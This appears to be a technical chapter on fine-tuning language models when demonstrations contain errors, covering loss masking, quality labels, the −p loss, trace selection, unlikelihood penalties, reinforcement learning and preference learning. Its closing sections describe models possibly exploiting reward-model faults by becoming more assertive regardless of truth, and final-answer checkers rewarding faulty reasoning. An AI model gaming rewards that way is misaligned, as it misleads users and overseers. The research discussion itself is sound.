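A developer can use a loss mask to keep a flawed passage in a demonstration without training the model to write it. Han and colleagues do this with the wrong first answers in their demonstrations. Such a demonstration might begin with "17 × 24 = 418", continue with the critique that 340 plus 68 is 408, and end with the corrected product. The model sees 418 in its prefix and learns to find and correct the error, but training doesn't make it more likely to write 418.

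To test the mask, Han and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without it. Accuracy fell on every benchmark they used, and they attribute the drop to the model learning the faulty reasoning in the first answers.

The method suits these demonstrations because a correction follows each mistake. In a trace without corrections, the developer would also have to mask the later steps that build on the mistake, which could leave little to train on.

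Masking also requires someone to locate the flawed passage. Han and colleagues avoid a detailed search by masking all of a wrong first answer, but this discards the training signal from its correct steps too. They need teacher models to write the critiques and revisions, and they keep a demonstration only if its final answer is correct. Several different models wrote the first answers, so a student model practises on other models' mistakes, although it has to find its own when it is used.

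### Labelling answers as good or bad

Another option is to keep all the demonstrations and add a quality label to each prompt, such as "good answer" or "bad answer". The model trains with ordinary cross-entropy, and the developer puts "good answer" in every prompt when the model is in use.

Suppose again that seven in ten demonstrators name Canberra as Australia's capital and three in ten name Sydney. If a reviewer labels 90 percent of the answers of each kind correctly, the "good" answers consist of 63 percent of all the demonstrations, which say Canberra, and 3 percent, which say Sydney. After a prompt with the "good" label, the optimal probability for Sydney is

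$$\frac{0.03}{0.63 + 0.03} \approx 0.045$$

compared with 0.3 without labels. A filter that kept only the answers labelled "good" would have exactly the same optimum. Labels can do better than a filter only because the bad answers also train the model on things that good and bad answers have in common, such as vocabulary, format and valid intermediate steps. This should help most when good answers are scarce, as in the experiment with 512 correct traces. That experiment had no labels, however, so it can't show how much they would add.

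Labelling teaches the model to write bad answers on request, and a developer would have to test whether training on those answers also affects responses to prompts without the "bad" label. The model must also connect the label with quality. If most of the bad answers in the dataset are short, it may learn to associate the "good" label with length instead.

A label can also come after the answer, in which case the model learns to predict it. By the chain rule of probability, the two arrangements describe the same joint distribution:

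$$p(\text{label} \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, \text{label}) \;=\; p(a \mid x)\; p(\text{label} \mid x, a)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $a$ the answer. Putting the label first lets training separate good answers from bad ones. If the label comes last, the model learns to judge answers but still imitates every one. In the critiques by Han and colleagues, the label comes last, as a verdict of true or false, which is why wrong first answers have to be masked.

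Before training, Qwen2.5 7B judged its own answers to maths problems correctly 56 percent of the time, mostly because it approved too many wrong ones. Fine-tuning raised this to 72 percent, and reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate verdicts raised it to 87 percent. Each version judged its own answers, so the three figures cover different sets of answers.

### Replacing −log p with −p

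Changing the loss function needs no reviewer and no answer key. Instead of the negative logarithm of the demonstrated token's probability, training can minimise the negative probability itself. The derivative of a softmax probability gives

$$\frac{\partial(-p_y)}{\partial z_j} = p_y\left(p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]\right)$$

This is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y$, the probability of the demonstrated token. The gradient on that token's logit therefore has magnitude $p_y(1 - p_y)$ instead of $1 - p_y$.

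| Demonstrated answer | Its probability | Push with −log p | Push with −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Sydney | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Canberra | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The top two rows describe the model from the earlier example, and the bottom two describe a more knowledgeable one. Unlike with cross-entropy, training on the true answer now moves the model more than training on the false one, slightly for the first model and about twice as much for the second. After a step of size 1 towards "Sydney", the first model would give Sydney a probability of 0.32, so it would still usually answer "Canberra". The same step under cross-entropy would raise that probability to 0.57.

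The new loss also has a different minimum when demonstrators disagree. If seven in ten demonstrations say Canberra and three say Sydney, the average loss is $-(0.7\,p_{\text{Canberra}} + 0.3\,p_{\text{Sydney}})$, which is lowest when Canberra has a probability of 1. Training therefore favors the most common answer, as greedy decoding does, and both fail when most demonstrators share a misconception. If a question has only one demonstration, −p and cross-entropy are both lowest when the model reproduces it, so −p delays learning a false answer but doesn't prevent it.

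Training with −p slows the learning of true answers just as much as false ones when the model gives them low probability. Suppose the model wrongly gives Sydney 0.70 and Canberra 0.25. With −p, a careful demonstrator's "Canberra" gets a push of 0.19, slightly less than the 0.21 for a careless demonstrator's "Sydney". The delay is much longer when the right answer starts out very improbable. In the earlier example with two possible answers, cross-entropy took 9 steps to make the demonstrated answer the likelier one from a probability of 0.25, and 40 steps from 0.001. With −p, it takes about 25 and 5,000 steps.

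The −p loss therefore uses the model's existing predictions as a substitute for information about quality, as the entropy penalty does. Whether this helps depends on how often those predictions are right.

### Where the −p loss helps

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derived the same gradient in a different way. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies the cross-entropy loss on each token by that token's probability and treats the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient, which requires changing one line of code. They trained five models on 100,000 maths solutions from NuminaMath and tested them on five benchmarks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, average accuracy was 15.9 percent before training, 18.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 percent after dynamic fine-tuning. The other four models also did better with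 dynamic fine-tuning.

They explain the improvement by rewriting the cross-entropy gradient as reinforcement learning in which an answer earns a reward only if it matches the demonstration. The reward is divided by the answer's probability, which they argue makes gradients excessively large for improbable answers. However, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to each logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. At the logits, the method changes how much weight improbable tokens receive relative to probable ones.

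Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested directly whether those tokens are the problem. They kept cross-entropy but masked out of the loss every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 17.0 percent with ordinary cross-entropy, 32.0 percent with the mask and 32.8 percent with −p. Nearly all of the improvement can therefore come from ignoring improbable tokens.

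The same study also shows where ignoring low-probability tokens does harm. It measures how much a model already knows about a subject by the average probability the model gives to the demonstrated tokens before fine-tuning. This was around 0.8 for maths and 0.5 for medical reasoning, but only 0.01 for puzzles with letters drawn in text characters, which are rare in pretraining data. The −p loss worked better for maths, the two losses were about equally good for medicine, and cross-entropy worked better for the puzzles. This is probably because −p multiplies cross-entropy's push by the token's probability. At a probability of 0.01, the push is a hundred times smaller, so the model barely begins to learn.

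The kind of demonstration matters even within maths. Yu and colleagues compared the losses on simple solutions from NuminaMath (426 tokens on average), medium-length traces (1,337 tokens) and complex traces (9,062 tokens). Qwen3-4B generated the medium and complex traces, using its "thinking" mode for the complex ones. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, first with −log p and then with −p.

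| Student | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8% → 37.4% | 42.8% → 44.1% | 45.6% → 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3% → 43.0% | 47.5% → 48.4% | 56.1% → 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% → 33.9% | 39.2% → 39.6% | 46.4% → 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3% → 21.8% | 29.2% → 29.6% | 30.3% → 23.3% |

They suggest that improbable tokens in simple solutions are mostly noise, whereas in complex traces many of them mark important changes of direction in the reasoning, such as "wait" or "alternatively". A model that doesn't learn these tokens can't reproduce the reasoning. As evidence, they note that after training on complex traces, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 29,000 tokens per answer with −p and 14,000 with cross-entropy, as if training with −p had not taught it when to stop. But in their results for Qwen3-4B-Base, answers were shorter with −p, at 6,000 tokens compared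 with 12,000 with cross-entropy. That model had no trouble stopping and may instead have failed to learn the long exploration.

The comparison also changes more than the complexity of the traces, because the simple solutions came from a different source and the models trained on them for one pass instead of three. Whatever caused the reversal, the choice of demonstrations mattered more than the choice of loss in the left half of the table. All four students did better with cross-entropy on the medium traces than with −p on the simple ones.

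Part of the advantage of −p may come from how the researchers sampled the answers. Both Wu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of 1, which favours models that concentrate probability on their most likely tokens. On the medium traces, −p slightly raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy per attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 69.6 to 62.5 percent. The same share fell from 68.1 to 61.0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but changed little for the other two models that Yu and colleagues tested this way. For the two models with large drops, −p seems to have narrowed the range of solutions.

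The −p loss also shows little sign of protecting a model from wrong answers in particular. Yu and colleagues trained four student models separately on correct and incorrect traces. Training on correct traces was better by an average of 1.0 percentage points with cross-entropy and 0.8 points with −p. If −p worked by ignoring errors, it would probably have narrowed that gap more.

### Surprising answers that pass a check

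The loss −p gives little weight to improbable tokens, whether they are errors or exactly what the model needs to learn. Once a verifier has removed the wrong answers, a developer can instead choose demonstrations to which the model assigns low probability.

Mu and colleagues did this with the 2 million verified traces. They measured each trace's perplexity under the model before fine-tuning and selected 50,000 traces with fairly high perplexity. To keep the hardest traces from dominating, they chose a target perplexity and took fewer traces at values further from it. Among traces with similar perplexity, they preferred longer ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 50,000 random traces and on the 50,000 with the lowest perplexity. All the models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded correct final answers. The table gives average accuracy on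 six maths benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning.

| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random traces | 20.2% → 22.7% | 35.7% → 37.8% |
| Most familiar traces | 18.1% → 19.4% | 30.4% → 33.5% |
| Surprising correct traces | 26.2% → 28.4% | 38.8% → 41.3% |
| Surprising correct traces, with a penalty on confident errors | 25.6% → 29.0% | 37.0% → 41.3% |

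Surprising correct traces produced the best results from fine-tuning alone. Their greater length doesn't explain this, because long but familiar traces were only slightly better than other familiar ones. The new method also verified traces, so some of its advantage over random traces may come from that filter. Selection can still bring large gains. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 150,000 selected traces performed almost as well as one trained on the full set of 2.6 million maths traces and 1.3 million code traces.

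The results are consistent with those for −p. DeepSeek-R1's traces are long and exploratory, like the complex traces with which cross-entropy did better, and the verifier had already removed those with wrong final answers. In such data, text to which the model gives low probability is more likely to be worth learning.

The choice of demonstrations still mattered after 1,600 updates of reinforcement learning for the smaller model and 1,200 for the larger one. Reinforcement learning added between 1 and 4 points to each model's score, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on random traces still scored lower than the one trained on surprising traces had without it. The scores after reinforcement learning are probably a little too high, because Mu and colleagues kept whichever saved version of a model did best on one of the six benchmarks.

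### Lowering the probability of confident errors

The penalty in the table's last row uses wrong answers as examples of what not to write. Mu and colleagues had a fine-tuned model solve problems, kept its incorrect traces and selected 50,000 to which the original model gave the highest probabilities. On each token of these traces, they applied the unlikelihood loss, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2020:

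$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1 - p_y)$$

Minimising this loss lowers the token's logit by an amount proportional to $p_y$ and raises every other logit $z_j$ in proportion to $p_y p_j/(1 - p_y)$. If the wrong answer "Sydney" has a probability of 0.25, its logit falls by 0.25, while Canberra's rises by 0.23 and Melbourne's by 0.02. Most of the probability taken from the error goes to the alternative that was already most probable. If Sydney's probability were 0.70, its logit would fall by 0.70, so the loss acts most strongly on confident errors.

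A reasoning trace complicates this, because most of its tokens may be right even when its final answer is wrong. The loss pushes down on each token by an amount equal to the probability the model gives it, so it pushes hardest on the tokens the model is most confident in, including routine arithmetic and punctuation. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, of which one is wrong. If the model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.9 and the others an average of 0.74, the wrong token receives a downward push of 0.9, while the correct tokens receive a total of 739.

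This probably explains why the penalty has to be so weak. Mu and colleagues multiplied it by 0.0001 before adding it to the cross-entropy on the correct traces. With a multiplier of 0.0003, the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 35.4 to 26.7 percent. At 0.0005 it was 30.2 percent, so the effect is large but doesn't grow steadily with the multiplier.

Even at the best setting, the penalty slightly lowered accuracy after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 0.6 points higher than it did without the penalty, and the larger model scored the same. Mu and colleagues value the penalty because it keeps the model's answers more varied at the start of reinforcement learning, when the model needs to try different approaches. To use it, a developer has to generate and check many additional traces.

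### Scoring the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, information about quality enters as a score for answers that the model has written itself. Let $r_v$ be the reward for answer $v$, and let $J = \sum_v p_v r_v$ be the average reward. The gradient of $J$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j} = p_j\,(r_j - J)$$

so training raises the logits of answers that score above average and lowers the others. If "Canberra" earns 1 and all other answers earn 0, the average reward in the running example is 0.70. Canberra's logit rises by 0.21, and Sydney's falls by 0.175.

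When the demonstrator writes "Canberra", the −p loss makes exactly the same changes as reinforcement learning with a reward based on an answer key. As Wu and colleagues describe, minimising −p is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the demonstration. If the demonstrator wrongly writes "Sydney", the −p loss raises Sydney's logit, while the answer-key reward still raises Canberra's. Both methods work poorly when the correct answer is unlikely. If the model gives it a probability of 0.001, the model will rarely write it and so will rarely earn a reward for it.

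Scoring complete answers avoids the restrictions of teacher forcing, because the model trains on its own prefixes and the score can depend on whether the whole answer is correct. Most of the computation goes into generating the answers. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote eight answers of up to 8,000 tokens to each problem, and training compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the others in its group. They applied this method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), to three instruction-tuned models, with and without first fine-tuning them on about 7,000 correct reasoning traces written by a larger model. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

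| Model | Before training | GRPO alone | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 46.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 34.1% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7% | 31.6% | 33.4% |

For the Qwen models, imitating correct traces first made almost no difference. For all three models, GRPO alone also beat fine-tuning alone on critiques and revisions. These comparisons favour scoring over imitation, but they aren't entirely fair to it, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used different maths problems. All three models had also learned to follow instructions before the experiment.

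### Learning from people's preferences

An answer key can't score a summary or a piece of advice. For such tasks, developers can ask people to compare two answers and train a reward model to predict which one they prefer. In the version by Stiennon and colleagues, the loss for a comparison in which people preferred answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, a) - r(x, b)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss can treat an invented fact and a harmless synonym differently, provided that the people making the comparisons do.

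The method produced an early example of a model whose answers people preferred to the demonstrations it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. Raters gave the top score to 45 percent of the summaries from their 6.7-billion-parameter model, roughly twice the rate for the Reddit users' summaries and for those of a same-sized model that had only imitated the users. The model had learned to write longer summaries, but raters still preferred them to the users' about 65 percent of the time after the researchers corrected for length.

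The earlier imitation still affects the result, because developers usually penalise the model for moving away from the fine-tuned version. Stiennon and colleagues subtract $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ from the reward, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ are the probabilities of the answer under the current and the fine-tuned model. With this penalty, the optimal probabilities are

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x, a)/\beta}$$

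Suppose one false demonstration has reduced Canberra's probability to 0.38, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum raises Canberra's probability to 0.82. If many false demonstrations had reduced it to 0.01, the same reward would raise it only to 0.07. A smaller penalty would allow a larger correction, but it would also let the model exploit any faults in the reward model.

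### Judges have biases too

Raters can also introduce errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of language models' answers and another group to mark specific errors in them. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did, probably because finding a factual error takes more work than noticing a refusal.

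They then tested whether tone affects how many errors people find. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. They themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68.

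A reward model trained on such ratings would probably learn to score confident answers highly, and reinforcement learning would then make them more common, whether or not they were true. The evidence that this happens is limited. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than other models whose answers received similar ratings. They call this finding preliminary, and the models they compared differed in many other ways. The correlation between assertiveness and ratings could also arise partly because people perceive good answers as more assertive.

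Developers can reduce such biases by training and supervising their raters. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions and regular feedback. These raters agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Even with high agreement, raters and researchers could share a bias, such as a preference for longer summaries.

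A program that checks the final answer isn't influenced by tone, but it would give full reward to faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, such as the miscounted course programmes in *Shape of Thought*.
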